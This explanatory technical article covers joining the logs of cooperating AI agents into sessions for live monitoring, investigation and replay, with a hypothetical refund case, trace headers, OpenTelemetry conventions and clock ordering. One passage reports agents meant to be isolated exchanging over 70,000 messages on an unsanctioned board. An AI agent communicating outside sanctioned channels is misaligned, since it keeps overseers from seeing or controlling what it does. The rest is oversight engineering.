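# Linking the actions of cooperating AI agents into one session for oversight and replay

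## What counts as one session when several agents do the work?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software. The model proposes a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result as input for the next step. A tool call is a request that makes the software do something, such as read a file or send a payment. The software usually keeps a transcript, which is an ordered record of one agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. When a single agent does all the work, its transcript is most of what a supervisor needs.

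Developers often split a task among several agents. A coordinator divides the work and assigns the parts to sub-agents. Each agent has its own transcript, often on a different machine and sometimes in a different company. Overseeing the group, whether a developer is looking for a fault or a program is watching for dangerous actions, first requires joining these transcripts. The joined record is a session, meaning all the recorded actions, by any agent, that someone has grouped as serving one task or joint activity. This definition doesn't specify who groups the actions or by what rule.

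### Why separate transcripts do not add up

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents how delegation works in its agent software. A sub-agent normally receives only a text prompt from its parent agent, not the parent's conversation. (The exception is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far.) The sub-agent may then read dozens of files, but the parent receives only its final message, not its tool calls or their results, and may shorten that message before the user sees it. The software stores the sub-agent's transcript in a separate file. Sub-agents can start other sub-agents, so one prompt can produce a tree of agents, and Anthropic notes that its Opus 5 model delegates more readily than earlier models did.

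This design keeps the parent's working context short, but a long piece of work appears in the parent's transcript as one question and one answer.

Much of a session's work can lie outside the main transcript. In a worked example from OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the company's tool for viewing agent records, a root agent and two sub-agents worked for 1 minute 37 seconds and made ten tool calls. The root agent made six of the calls, but five of those only started the sub-agents or waited for them. The sub-agents ran the command and fetched the documents, using 124,511 of the session's 252,468 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), just under half.

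A hypothetical refund shows what can go wrong when a task passes between agents. A customer asks a shop's intake agent, A, for £40 back on one damaged kettle. A tells a coordinator, B, to "refund the damaged kettle from order 881". B asks a records agent, C, and a policy agent, D, in parallel. C returns "ten kettles, £400" and D returns "refund allowed". B then tells E, a payments agent run by another company, to refund £400. E pays the customer that amount, ten times the sum requested, using a key that all the shop's agents share, which is a secret code the payment system accepts as proof of permission.

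| Party | What its log holds | What its log lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, intake | The request for £40 on one kettle; the instruction to B; B's closing report | The answers from C and D; the instruction to E |
| B, coordinator | A's instruction; the questions to C and D and their answers; the instruction to E | The £40 and the customer's own words |
| C, records | B's question; the lookup of order 881; "ten kettles, £400" | What B did with the total |
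| D, policy | B's question; the shop's rule; "refund allowed" | The sum that B told E to pay |
| E, payments | The instruction to refund £400; the payment | The kettle, the customer's request and the policy check |
| Payment system | £400, the time and the shared key | Which agent used the key |

No log contains both £40 and £400, unless B's closing report to A names the sum. A left the £40 out of its instruction, and B received nothing else, so B's transcript doesn't contain it. C's answer was true, and D's was true for one kettle. Only B's transcript looks odd when read alone, because it starts with one damaged kettle and ends with a refund of the price of ten. A careful reader might guess the error from that, but would need A's log to confirm what the customer wanted and E's log, which belongs to another company, to check the payment. No log contains a decision that £400 was the right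 amount. D allowed a refund without naming a sum, B chose the sum, and the key allowed the payment.

Laying the six logs side by side would show both the £40 and the £400, but not which entry led to which. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record and explain what agents do, separates what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. C's total plainly influenced the £400 refund but did not support it, because the price of an order is no ground for refunding the whole order. So a joined record also needs links between entries, which software usually makes by passing identifiers from one agent to the next.

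### Where to draw the boundary

The word "session" does not determine which agents' records belong together. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for how software labels its records of agent activity, has one identifier for a conversation and describes it as "session, thread". In OpenAI's tool, a session can hold several turns, each a cycle of work, and a trace covers the steps within one turn, including the work of sub-agents. Anthropic places sub-agents within a single session, but its product also offers independent sessions that run in parallel, sessions that send each other messages, and teams of sessions that Claude starts and supervises. When such a team shares a task, no single session covers all of its work.

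| Boundary | What it includes in the refund case | What it omits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One user conversation | Everything the customer and A write to each other, including a complaint the next day | B, C, D and E, unless the software files their work under the conversation |
| One request | All the work between the customer's message and A's reply, if the links reach every agent | Earlier messages, and any correction afterwards |
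| One task over several days | The request, the wrong payment, the complaint and the recovery of £360 | Other customers' refunds that went wrong in the same way |
| One launch of many agents | Every refund that the shop's agents handled after that morning's start | E, which the other company started |
| Every agent that in fact exchanged information | All five agents, whoever runs them | Agents that worked on related tasks without any contact |

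A user conversation is a less natural unit for a session when each agent is a separate service. Many such services communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents. A2A has a "context" identifier for a continuing exchange and a "task" identifier for one unit of work within it. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, documentation from a company that sells software for connecting business systems, explains how these identifiers are handled in a chain of agents. Each coordinator that receives a request creates a new pair of identifiers for it. A coordinator in the middle keeps a mapping between the pair it gave its client and the pair it got from the next agent down, and the client never sees the downstream pair. Under this scheme, A's conversation with B and B's conversation with E would have different identifiers, and only B would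 hold the mapping between them, so each "conversation" would cover only one pair of agents.

Treating a single request as the session is tidier and suits a question like "why did this reply take so long?", but it can leave out essential information. Suppose the customer writes about the £40 in one message, A asks for the order number, and the customer's second message is just "881". The work starts from the second message, so a record that begins there doesn't include the £40.

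If a session covers a whole task, its boundary depends on when the task ends. Under A2A, according to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, a finished task cannot restart, and every follow-up becomes a new task in the same context. In the project's example of a trip to Helsinki, the flight, the hotel, a snowmobile activity and a spa reservation are four tasks. This helps with bookkeeping because each result traces back to exactly one task, but the traveller would probably call the whole trip one task. Time is also a problem, because MuleSoft's software keeps an agent's memory of a context for 24 hours by default and 30 days at most, and caps it at roughly the latest 200 messages. With the default setting, a customer who complains on the third day reaches an agent with no memory of the refund. The memory is meant to help the agent carry on a conversation, and it is a poor audit log because it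 leaves out tool calls and their results.

Treating all agents launched together as one session is easy for an operator who starts many at once. Anthropic offers a separate tool for runs that coordinate dozens to hundreds of agents. But grouping agents by launch reflects how the operator chose to run them, so one session can include hundreds of unrelated refunds and leave out the agent that made the payment.

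Each of these boundaries relies on something that someone set up beforehand, whether a chat window, a request, a task number or a start command. Unplanned cooperation may not follow any of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. If each agent had been treated as its own session, that activity would have been recorded as some 1,200 unrelated runs.

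Grouping agents by actual exchange would catch such a case, but nobody can draw the boundary until the exchanges have happened and someone has found evidence of them. The group also has no natural limit. C answers questions about every order in the shop, so every refund connects to every other through C. An investigator has to cut somewhere, perhaps by keeping only the exchanges whose content could have influenced the payment.

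It is probably safer to record events so that they can be regrouped later, and to choose the session boundary once the question is clear. Regrouping depends on which fields each event has. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they take effect, treats a complete run as the events of the main agent and every sub-agent it invoked. Each event names its actor and has one of four types: thinking, message, tool call or observation. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software in which each event has a kind, a session, a turn, a time and a payload. The software separately records which parent session started which sub-agent. Events have no separate field for the actor, so regrouping them by agent depends on the payload and the record of parent sessions. Search tools can also impose a boundary. OpenAI's filter for finding an agent's sessions matches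 only the root agent, so filtering for C would miss the sessions in which C worked as a sub-agent.

### Three uses, and what each demands of the record

People want joined sessions so they can watch agents live, investigate afterwards, and replay what happened. A record that works well for one of these purposes can fail for another.

Live monitoring puts speed first. To stop the £400 payment, a monitor has to decide after B has composed its instruction and before E pays. *Blocking at the Boundary* describes auditing as a choice to pass or block a message or tool call that is complete but has not yet been sent. Under its definition, sending information to a party outside the agent system is an audit point, but starting a sub-agent is not. So if E is an outside party, the monitor can check B's message to E. If E counts as B's sub-agent, the first checkpoint is presumably the payment itself,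 inside the other company's software.

The monitor also needs the £40 figure at that moment, and neither B nor E has it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system that enforces safety rules across many agents and handles this kind of gap by keeping session state outside them. That state records sensitive or policy-relevant values that appeared earlier, which agent saw them, and which rules apply. Matching values across agents is difficult, and the system's test cases include partly rewritten values and short numbers that happen to overlap. A figure like 400 could be a price or a stock count. Timing also limits which record the monitor can use. OpenAI builds its traces only after a turn ends and provides a separate stream of live events in the meantime, so in the refund case the joined record would arrive after the money had gone.

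An investigator can wait but needs a complete record. The default settings may not provide one, because under the OpenTelemetry conventions, recording the text of messages and of an agent's standing instructions is opt-in. A shop that never switched this on could establish that A had called B, and when, but it would not have the words of the instruction, which is where the £40 disappeared. Shops have sensible reasons to leave text out, mainly privacy, but an investigator then cannot use the log to answer the question that the refund raises.

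Jin and colleagues set a stricter rule for tool calls. Every call that runs must leave a permission decision, a start and an end in the record, in that order, and a refused or cancelled call must leave a decision and a cancelled outcome. An investigator who finds a start without an end knows that something is missing. This is a design requirement, and the paper doesn't measure how reliably the software meets it. The software also redacts events before passing them to the surrounding application, which protects secrets but may remove details an investigator later wants.

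Replay requires the fullest record. Showing the recorded events in order requires only their content and sequence, but running the agents again requires the conditions under which they first ran. A session in Agentao stores the conversation state, task details, the permissions in force, references to memory, and pointers to the replay records, which the software can add to but not overwrite. Even that may not be enough if the outside world has since changed. To find out whether B would have refunded £40 if A had passed the figure along, someone would have to give B the answers that C and D originally returned, because a fresh lookup of order 881 might now show a £400 refund.

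## How do identifiers tie the actions of several agents together?

Engineers had to deal with scattered logs long before agents existed. One click on a shopping site can set dozens of programs working on as many machines, and when the page loads slowly, no single log shows where the time went. The usual remedy is distributed tracing, in which every program attaches a shared identifier to its records of a request and passes the identifier on with each call it makes. Google made the design widely known in 2010, when Sigelman and colleagues described the company's internal tracing system in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*. Most current tools descend from it. (Dapper itself drew on earlier research systems, among them Magpie and X-Trace.)

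A trace is the linked record of one request's path through several programs, and a span is one timed operation within it. Programs build a trace as follows:

1. The program that receives the original request generates a random trace ID. It also generates a span ID for its own operation and notes the start time.
2. When it calls another program, it sends the trace ID and its own span ID along with the message. Engineers call this context propagation.
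3. The receiving program keeps the trace ID, generates a new span ID for its own work, and records the sender's span ID as its parent span ID.
4. Each program sends its finished spans to a common store.
5. Software at the store groups the spans by trace ID and places each one under its parent.

No program needs to see the whole trace. Each one only has to copy two identifiers correctly.

### The header, field by field

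Programs from different makers can only do this if they agree on a format. *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines one. It uses a header called traceparent, which is a labelled line that a program sends before a message's content over HTTP, the protocol of the web. One example in the standard is `00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`. Hyphens separate its four fields, which are written in hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

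| Field | Value in the example | Length | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| version | 00 | 2 characters | The version of the header format |
| trace-id | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | 32 characters | The whole trace; all zeros is invalid |
| parent-id | b7ad6b7169203331 | 16 characters | The sender's span; all zeros is invalid |
| trace-flags | 01 | 2 characters | Eight on-off switches, of which this version uses one, "sampled": the sender may have recorded its span |

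The name "parent-id" can be confusing because the field holds the sender's own span ID, which becomes a parent ID only when the receiver records it. According to the web reference http.dev, the trace ID stays constant along the whole path while the parent ID changes at every hop. Those two facts are enough to build a tree.

A companion header, tracestate, holds up to 32 entries in which tracing vendors keep their own identifiers. When a request passes from one vendor's system to another's, the second system adds its entry to the left of the older one, which it leaves in place. Both headers exist only to let someone match records, and W3C forbids vendors to put personal or otherwise sensitive information in either. In the refund case, the £40 that the customer asked for would therefore not appear in the headers, but they can lead an investigator to A's log, where the amount is recorded.

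### The refund as a trace

Suppose all five agents in the refund case, including the payments agent E at the other company, pass the header on and send their spans to one store. The table shows what the store might hold, with two-character span IDs in place of real ones. Every row has the same trace ID. The times come from each agent's own machine.

| Span ID | Parent | Agent | Operation | Recorded start and end (seconds) |
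| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | none | A, intake | Handle the customer's message | 0.0 to 9.0 |
| b1 | a1 | B, coordinator | Carry out A's instruction | 0.4 to 8.6 |
| c1 | b1 | C, records | Answer B's question about the order | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| c2 | c1 | C, records | Look up order 881 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| d1 | b1 | D, policy | Answer B's question about refunds | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| e1 | b1 | E, payments | Carry out B's instruction | 2.0 to 6.0 |
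| e2 | e1 | E, payments | Send the payment | 3.0 to 5.5 |

To rebuild the tree, start with the one row that has no parent, a1. Put every row whose parent is a1 beneath it, which gives b1. Then put c1, d1 and e1 under b1, and continue until no rows remain:

```
a1  A handles the customer's message
└── b1  B carries out A's instruction
    ├── c1  C answers about the order
    │   └── c2  C looks up order 881
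    ├── d1  D answers about refunds
    └── e1  E carries out B's instruction
        └── e2  E sends the payment
```

Someone who starts from the payment can now go from e2 to e1, b1 and a1, reaching the customer's message in four rows. Laying the six logs side by side gave no such path. The path shows only that A called B and B called E, not what any of them wrote.

### When a decision has two sources

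B chose £400 after reading C's total and D's "refund allowed", but the tree doesn't record that dependence. It shows C's, D's and E's spans as three children of b1, and would look the same if B had ignored C's and D's answers and made up the amount.

B's software could record the choice as a separate span, b2, between b1 and e1. But b2 needs a parent, and a span has only one. Making either C's span, c1, or D's span, d1, the parent would leave out the other agent and misstate who called whom.

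OpenTelemetry provides span links for such cases. A span link is an entry inside one span that holds the trace ID and span ID of another. A span can have any number of links, and a link can point to a span in a different trace. Here b2 would keep b1 as its parent and have links to c1 and d1. The record is then a graph, in which several paths can lead to the same span.

Someone still has to decide which links to write. B's software can't observe which words the model relied on, so a workable rule is to link every result that entered the model's input before the decision. This gives a useful list of the answers that could have influenced the £400. But a long-running coordinator may have hundreds of results in its input, and the list may include nearly every earlier result. Finding out which answer made the difference requires other methods.

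### Why clocks cannot settle the order

The clock on E's machine runs two seconds slow, so the log records E as starting work at 2.0 seconds when it actually started at 4.0. The log also records D's answer at 2.2 and C's at 3.0. An investigator who trusted these times would conclude that B ordered the payment without waiting for either answer, and might blame B for the wrong thing.

Clocks on separate machines drift apart. Programs can correct them over a network, but the correction depends on how long a message took to arrive, which neither machine can measure exactly on its own. Synchronized clocks are often accurate enough for agents that take several seconds over each step. They are less reliable for parallel tool calls made a few milliseconds apart, or when nobody outside a company checks its clocks.

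*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Leslie Lamport, 1978) proposes a method that needs no clock. Each program keeps a counter, adds one for every event, and sends the counter's value with each message. When a program receives a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the value in the message. In the refund case, suppose C's counter is at 11 from earlier orders, E's is at 3, and the others are at 0. The customer's message raises A's counter to 1.

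| Event | Calculation | Counter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sends its instruction to B | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| B receives it | larger of 0 and 2, plus 1 | 3 |
| B sends its question to C | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| B sends its question to D | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| D receives the question | larger of 0 and 5, plus 1 | 6 |
| D sends "refund allowed" | 6 + 1 | 7 |
| B receives D's answer | larger of 5 and 7, plus 1 | 8 |
| C receives the question | larger of 11 and 4, plus 1 | 12 |
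| C looks up order 881 | 12 + 1 | 13 |
| C sends "ten kettles, £400" | 13 + 1 | 14 |
| B receives C's answer | larger of 8 and 14, plus 1 | 15 |
| B sends its instruction to E | 15 + 1 | 16 |
| E receives it | larger of 3 and 16, plus 1 | 17 |
| E sends the payment | 17 + 1 | 18 |

If a series of messages leads from one event to another, the earlier event always has the smaller number. C's answer is numbered 14 and E's receipt of the instruction is numbered 17, which removes the suspicion that B ordered the payment before it had the total, whatever time E's clock recorded.

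The rule doesn't work backwards. B received D's answer at 8 and C looked up the order at 13, yet the lookup started first, at 1.4 seconds against about 2.2 on the shop's own clocks. No message connected those two events, so neither could have influenced the other and the numbers carry no information about their order. (Vector clocks, a later method, keep a separate counter for every program and can tell unconnected events apart from ordered ones.)

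The traceparent header has no field for a counter, so developers who want one must add it themselves. Without a counter, the parent links still give part of the order, since B must have sent its instruction before E could receive it. An investigator can also use B's log, which timestamps C's answer and the instruction to E using the same clock.

### Labels for what the agents did

The trace headers were designed for programs in general, and nothing in them distinguishes an agent from a database. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI supply the missing labels. They name the kinds of operation that a span can describe:

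- `create_agent` is the setting up of an agent, usually on a remote service.
- `invoke_agent` is a call that sets an agent to work.
- `execute_tool` is the running of a tool call.

In the refund example, B's call to E would be an `invoke_agent` span, and C's lookup would be an `execute_tool` span. When an agent runs as a separate service, OpenTelemetry recommends recording the `invoke_agent` span as a client span, which is created on the caller's side. The shop can therefore have a record that B called E even if E's company never shares a log.

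An `invoke_agent` span can also include the agent's name, version and unique identifier (`gen_ai.agent.id`). If the shop runs the same agent C for every order, those runs may all share one agent ID, and only the span ID identifies the run that looked up order 881.

The list of fields for tool calls is shorter. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes the tool's name and an identifier for the call, which helps match the model's request with its result. It lists neither an agent ID nor a conversation ID for `execute_tool`. A person who finds the payment span has to check its parent span to learn which agent made the payment. If the parent link is missing, the payment has no named agent unless the developers added their own field.

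A newer OpenTelemetry feature may help. The monitoring company Datadog (2026) reported in its June newsletter that OpenTelemetry had adopted context-scoped attributes, which let a developer attach a field once to a stretch of running work so that every span created within it inherits the field. A developer could attach the agent ID and the conversation ID this way. The feature is opt-in, and the libraries developers use still had to implement it.

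#### Joining several traces into one session

A trace normally covers one request, but a conversation usually has several. If the refund customer gives the order number in a second message, that message starts a second trace. The payment is in that trace, but the £40 is in the first one.

If A's software puts the same `gen_ai.conversation.id` on its spans in both traces, a search for that ID finds both. OpenTelemetry calls for the field only when the software has the value readily available, for instance because it manages the conversation's history. C and D never deal with the customer's conversation, so they may well lack the ID. In that case, the search first finds the spans with the conversation ID, then collects every span that shares a trace ID with one of them. The second step adds the spans from C, D and E, provided that the header reached those agents.

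OpenTelemetry's current list of fields, *Gen AI*, also has an `invoke_workflow` operation and a workflow name, such as "customer_support_pipeline". A workflow name groups every refund that passed through the same pipeline, for all customers. That could help someone looking for a repeated fault, but it won't isolate one customer's case.

#### Recording the words

The opt-in rule for message text also covers the arguments and results of tool calls. By default, the span for E's payment would include the payment tool's name but not the £400.

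OpenTelemetry says developers can record content in the spans themselves or keep it in separate storage and put a reference in the span. The first option suits testing. OpenTelemetry recommends the second for live systems that have a lot of data or handle sensitive data, and separate storage also allows tighter access controls. If developers install a routine to upload the content, it should run even for spans that the tracing software decides not to keep. Text can therefore be stored without its span, and someone then has to find another way to place it in the session. The April 2026 document still had a "TODO" note where a common format for the references should go.

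#### A standard still in motion

In April 2026 OpenTelemetry gave the agent conventions the status "Development". Two months later, in release 1.42.0, it moved them out of its main collection into a separate repository, along with the conventions for MCP, a protocol described below. Datadog says they were moved so that the group that writes them could work faster, without waiting for the main release cycle. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now holds only a notice of the change. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release as of August 21, 2026. Wang adds that the old definitions are deprecated only because they moved, not because OpenTelemetry has abandoned the work.

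OpenTelemetry asked the makers of existing recording software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so that customers' searches would keep working. Users have to select the latest version through a setting. Two agents in the same session can therefore comply with the conventions but follow different versions of them, which affects anyone joining their records now.

### What MCP and A2A carry

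Agents rarely exchange bare web requests. They often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model's software to outside tools and data, and they reach other agents through A2A. Each protocol has its own identifiers. The table describes the MCP version dated 18 June 2025, which is the example value for the protocol version field in OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *MCP*. That field is worth recording because the rules for identifiers can change between versions.

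| Identifier | What it joins | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP request ID | One request and its response | Everything else; another agent's software can use the same number |
| MCP session ID (optional, over HTTP) | The requests between one client and one tool server | The client's calls to other servers |
| A2A task ID | The messages and results of one unit of work | Any work that the receiving agent passes on as a new task |
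| A2A context ID | Several tasks in one continuing exchange | Exchanges under a different context ID |
| A2A reference task IDs | A new message and the earlier tasks it builds on | Earlier tasks that the sender didn't list |

Most of these identifiers were made to keep an exchange between two parties in order. They do that well, but none is guaranteed to carry through from the customer's message to E's payment. Under MuleSoft's scheme, for example, the connection depends on B's mapping.

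A trace ID can bridge that gap because it doesn't change between exchanges. In its guidance for businesses, the A2A Project advises clients and servers to pass the W3C headers along with their HTTP requests. If B does so, the two A2A exchanges have different task IDs but the same trace ID, so an investigator can match them without B's mapping.

MCP needs a different way to carry trace identifiers, because a client and a tool server on the same machine can exchange messages without HTTP, which leaves no header to put them in. The identifiers have to go inside the message, in `_meta`, a field the protocol reserves for extra data. According to Wang, OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions cover how to pass on W3C trace context and define spans for both client and server, but one can't assume that every MCP product already produces them.

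None of these identifiers establishes on whose authority an agent acted, which takes a different kind of record.

### How the links break

#### Missing and unchanged headers

The most common break occurs when a program in the middle doesn't pass the header on. The model can't make up for this, because the software around it handles headers, which normally never enter the model's input. If B's software omits the header, E's software receives a request that looks like the start of something new, and under the W3C standard it generates a new trace ID. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview* describes the same behaviour in Dapr, a toolkit for connecting services. The store ends up with one trace that stops at B and another that starts at E, both of which look complete and contain no errors.

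If the header is invalid, for example because its trace ID is all zeros or contains a forbidden character, the receiver discards it and starts a new trace.

The standard header may be lost when one agent passes work to another. Many developers write their own code for this, and many put tasks in a queue, a list from which another program takes work when it is free. The identifiers survive a queue only if someone saved them as part of the task. W3C defines the format for HTTP and leaves other channels to separate specifications, which it warns may be less mature. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, writes that the header won't be dropped, because tracing tools and middleware (the software that relays messages between programs) recognise it and must forward it, but that seems too hopeful for agents.

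Passing the header on unchanged causes a fault that is harder to notice than a broken link, because the trace has no odd beginning. The standard allows relays and programs that don't record spans to forward it unchanged. If B's software does this with the header it got from A, E's span has a1 as its parent, and the rebuilt tree shows A calling E directly, with no B in it. Someone using that tree to find a mistake would look in A's instruction to E, though A never sent E one.

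Developers can catch both faults by sending a harmless test refund through the whole system, then checking that the store has exactly one span without a parent and that every agent known to have taken part appears in the tree.

#### Company boundaries

E's company may have good reasons to refuse the shop's trace ID. A stranger could send a flood of requests with the "sampled" flag on and run up the company's tracing bill, or reuse one trace ID for unrelated requests until the records became useless. A receiver could also match several requests and draw conclusions about the caller, a privacy concern that W3C calls more theoretical than practical. The standard lets a company start a new trace for such reasons, but W3C asks vendors to do this rarely and suggests limiting it to particular kinds of request.

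A company that starts a new trace can still link its span to the trace ID and span ID that arrived in the header. Its own records then don't depend on an outside identifier, but someone can match the two traces later.

Even with an unbroken trace ID, the two companies' spans are stored separately, because E's software sends its spans to its own company's store. The shop can quote the trace ID when it asks for E's spans, but whether it gets them probably depends on the contract.

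#### Sampling

Busy systems often keep only some of their traces because, as W3C notes, recording everything under load takes too many resources. W3C gives the example of keeping 1 in 100 at random. If A decides at the start and every later program follows the flag, the refund has a 1 in 100 chance of being recorded in full and is otherwise not recorded at all. The results are worse when each program decides for itself. If five agents each keep half of their spans by separate coin flips, the chance that all five keep the same refund is 1 in 32, and most stored refunds will have missing spans.

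One remedy is for each program to calculate the decision from the trace ID. Every program has the same ID, so they all reach the same result. This works only if the IDs are random, and a later draft of the W3C standard adds a flag to mark random IDs.

Another method waits for the outcome and then keeps the traces that look interesting, usually the slow or failed ones. This suits a website, but it would probably discard the refund's trace, because E paid the £400 promptly and the payment system accepted it, so the request succeeded by every technical measure. Oversight needs a different rule, such as keeping every session that moves money. Storing seven more spans is likely to cost little compared with the several model calls that a single refund already involves.

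#### Retries and interrupted tasks

Suppose B gets no reply from E and sends the instruction again. If the software gives each attempt its own span ID, the tree has two `invoke_agent` spans under b1 but doesn't show whether the second was a retry of the same refund or a further refund. A link from the later span to the earlier one, marked as a retry, would identify it as a repeat. For tool calls, the call identifier can distinguish retries from new requests. When a model requests a payment once and the software tries it twice, both attempts should carry the same call identifier, whereas two requests from the model would normally have different ones. Whether the customer was paid twice has to be checked in the payment system's own log.

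Interruptions can also leave a trace split or incomplete. An agent may stop for two days until a manager approves a payment, and by then the program that held the trace ID in memory may have shut down. Unless someone saved the identifiers with the task, the resumed work starts a new trace. Tracing software also tends to send a span to the store only when the operation ends. If B crashes halfway, the spans of C and D arrive with b1 as their parent, but b1 never arrives. An investigator can then see that the spans belong together but has no record of the agent that called C and D. A conversation ID or an A2A context ID that outlasts the program can reconnect the pieces into one session.

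#### Different names for the same thing

OpenObserve's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions practical guide* gives the example of two engineers and a software framework that record the same model under the names `model`, `llm_model_name` and `openai.request.model`. Such mismatches can make searches incomplete. If one agent's software writes `gen_ai.conversation.id` and another's writes `session_id`, a search for the first name returns only part of the session, with no error message. The tree is unaffected because trace and span IDs have their own format.

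An abstract for Open Source Summit Europe (2026) describes OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and the conventions of individual frameworks as solving the same problems with incompatible names. In an abstract for another conference, Zach Groves, an engineer at Datadog, compared the data such tools send. He found that Strands, a framework for building agents, follows version 1.37 or later of the OpenTelemetry conventions, that OpenLLMetry mixes newer names with old and custom ones, and that OpenInference claims to be compatible with OpenTelemetry but doesn't use its generative AI fields. Some teams wrongly believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format. Datadog sells software that reads these formats, so it has an interest in the matter, but it also sees what customers send.

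Renaming the fields breaks every existing search that relies on the old names. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a proposal in the Drupal website software project, would avoid this by adding the standard fields beside the module's own and removing the old ones in a later version. Recording any framework also involves maintaining the recording code as the framework changes (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

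#### Shared memory and files

Everything so far assumes that one agent sends another a message that can carry an identifier, but agents can also influence each other through resources they share. Suppose C had saved "order 881: £400" in a shared notes file, and B read the file instead of asking C. There would be no call between them, and so no header to carry an identifier. The conventions have a field for the data source an agent consulted, which could show that B read the notes but not which agent wrote the entry.

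Developers can prevent this by storing the writer's trace ID and span ID with every entry. The reader's software then adds a span link back to the writer, as it would for an answer that arrived in a message. Without those IDs, an investigator has only the text of the note, the time of the last change, and whatever C's transcript contains about writing it.

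## How can actions be linked when no identifier was passed on?

If B's software dropped the trace header in the refund case and nobody saved an agent ID with the payment, an investigator tracing the £400 back to the customer's request has to infer the links from whatever the logs contain. The wording of messages, the files and records that agents share, the times of events, and the logs of the services that the agents acted on are all useful evidence, but they can also suggest links that never existed.

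### Matching the text of messages

B's transcript contains the instruction it sent, and E's transcript contains the instruction it received. If both read "refund £400 for order 881", a program can pair them. The program usually removes differences introduced in transport, such as extra spaces, and computes a short fingerprint of each text. Then it looks for a sent message and a later received message with the same fingerprint.

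A match is stronger evidence when the text is rare. Suppose B wrote only "refund £400", and E receives that text 30 times an hour from various clients. In the ten seconds after B sent its message, the expected number of unrelated arrivals is 30 × 10 / 3,600, or about 0.08, so a false match is possible but unlikely. If the clocks are so unreliable that the investigator has to allow five minutes, the expected number rises to 2.5 and the match is very weak evidence. With the order number included, the text is almost unique, so false matches are no longer a problem. Odd details like order numbers, misspellings and strange file names are better evidence than whole sentences of routine wording.

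Exact matching can also skip an agent. If B had forwarded A's instruction to E word for word, the text E received would match both A's and B's outgoing messages, and a program could wrongly link A directly to E. Picking the most recent sender avoids this mistake.

Agents often reword what they pass on, so exact matching fails to link the messages. A language model can match differently worded messages that make the same request, but this looser comparison also pairs more unrelated messages. If every message in a shop's system is about a refund, it could wrongly pair most of them.

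### Following a file from writer to reader

When B reads the £400 figure in C's note in a shared file, there is no message to match. If the file system logs reads and writes, an investigator can still connect each read to the latest write before it. Matching fingerprints of the file's content at both moments confirm that B read the version C wrote.

The read shows only that the text was available to B. If B lists a folder of 5,000 notes, all 5,000 titles may enter its input, and the rule would then produce 5,000 links. An investigator can keep only the links to notes whose details appear in B's next steps, but this misses any influence that left no visible sign.

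The "latest writer" may also be the wrong agent to link to. An agent that adds one line to a file often saves the whole file again, so it becomes the latest writer of every line, including those it did not change. If B and C both copied the £400 from the order database, B's figure would look as if it came from C's note, even though B never relied on that note.

### Aligning times

Researchers were inferring links from timing long before AI agents existed. *Performance Debugging for Distributed Systems of Black Boxes* (Aguilera, Mogul and colleagues, 2003) assumes no access to the programs' code and no shared identifiers, only a record of which machine sent each message, to which machine, and when.

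One of their methods uses the timing of calls and replies. In the refund case, B receives A's instruction at 0.4 seconds and finishes at 8.6, while its call to C runs from 1.0 to 3.0. The call to C falls within the time B spent on A's instruction, so B may have made the call as part of that work. When B is handling several instructions at once, the call may fit within more than one, and the method selects the match whose delay is most typical of the whole record.

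Their other method works without replies. It treats the messages from A to B as one signal over time and the messages from B to E as another, and slides one along the other. If B usually instructs E about 3.5 seconds after hearing from A, the two signals line up best at a shift of about 3.5 seconds.

Neither method requires any change to the programs, which helps when some of the agents belong to another company. But Aguilera and colleagues wanted to find the slow stages of a system, so they looked for typical behaviour across thousands of requests, while someone investigating the refund is interested in a single payment. Agents are also less regular than ordinary programs, since the same agent may answer in two seconds one time and read files for ten minutes the next. This probably blurs the patterns the methods depend on.

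Linking actions by timing can connect unrelated events that happen close together. Two agents that a scheduler starts at nine every morning will have closely matching bursts of activity even if they never communicate.

An investigator can correct the clocks using messages already paired with confidence. Suppose the order number links B's instruction to E's log and E's reply to B's log. On B's clock, the instruction left at 3.9 seconds and the reply arrived at 8.1. On E's clock, the instruction arrived at 2.0 and the reply left at 6.0. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so the instruction's times show that E's clock is at least 1.9 seconds behind B's, and the reply's times show that it is at most 2.1 seconds behind. Adding two seconds to all of E's times puts the payment in its proper place.

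### Using the logs of the services acted upon

The payment system has its own log, which doesn't depend on what any agent's software recorded. It shows what took effect, including payments missing from every transcript.

The shop's agents share one key, so the key doesn't show which of them acted. An investigator should search the transcripts for a tool call with the same sum at about the same time, rather than blame whichever agent was busy then, which may be the wrong one. This search again depends on matching text and aligning clocks.

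Combining methods helps most when they can't fail for the same reason. For example, a rare order number in two transcripts and a matching entry in the payment system are good support for a link, but two matching phrases from the same message template are hardly better than one. Inferred links are worth storing apart from recorded ones, with their supporting evidence, so that someone can later remove a weak link without damaging the rest of the session.

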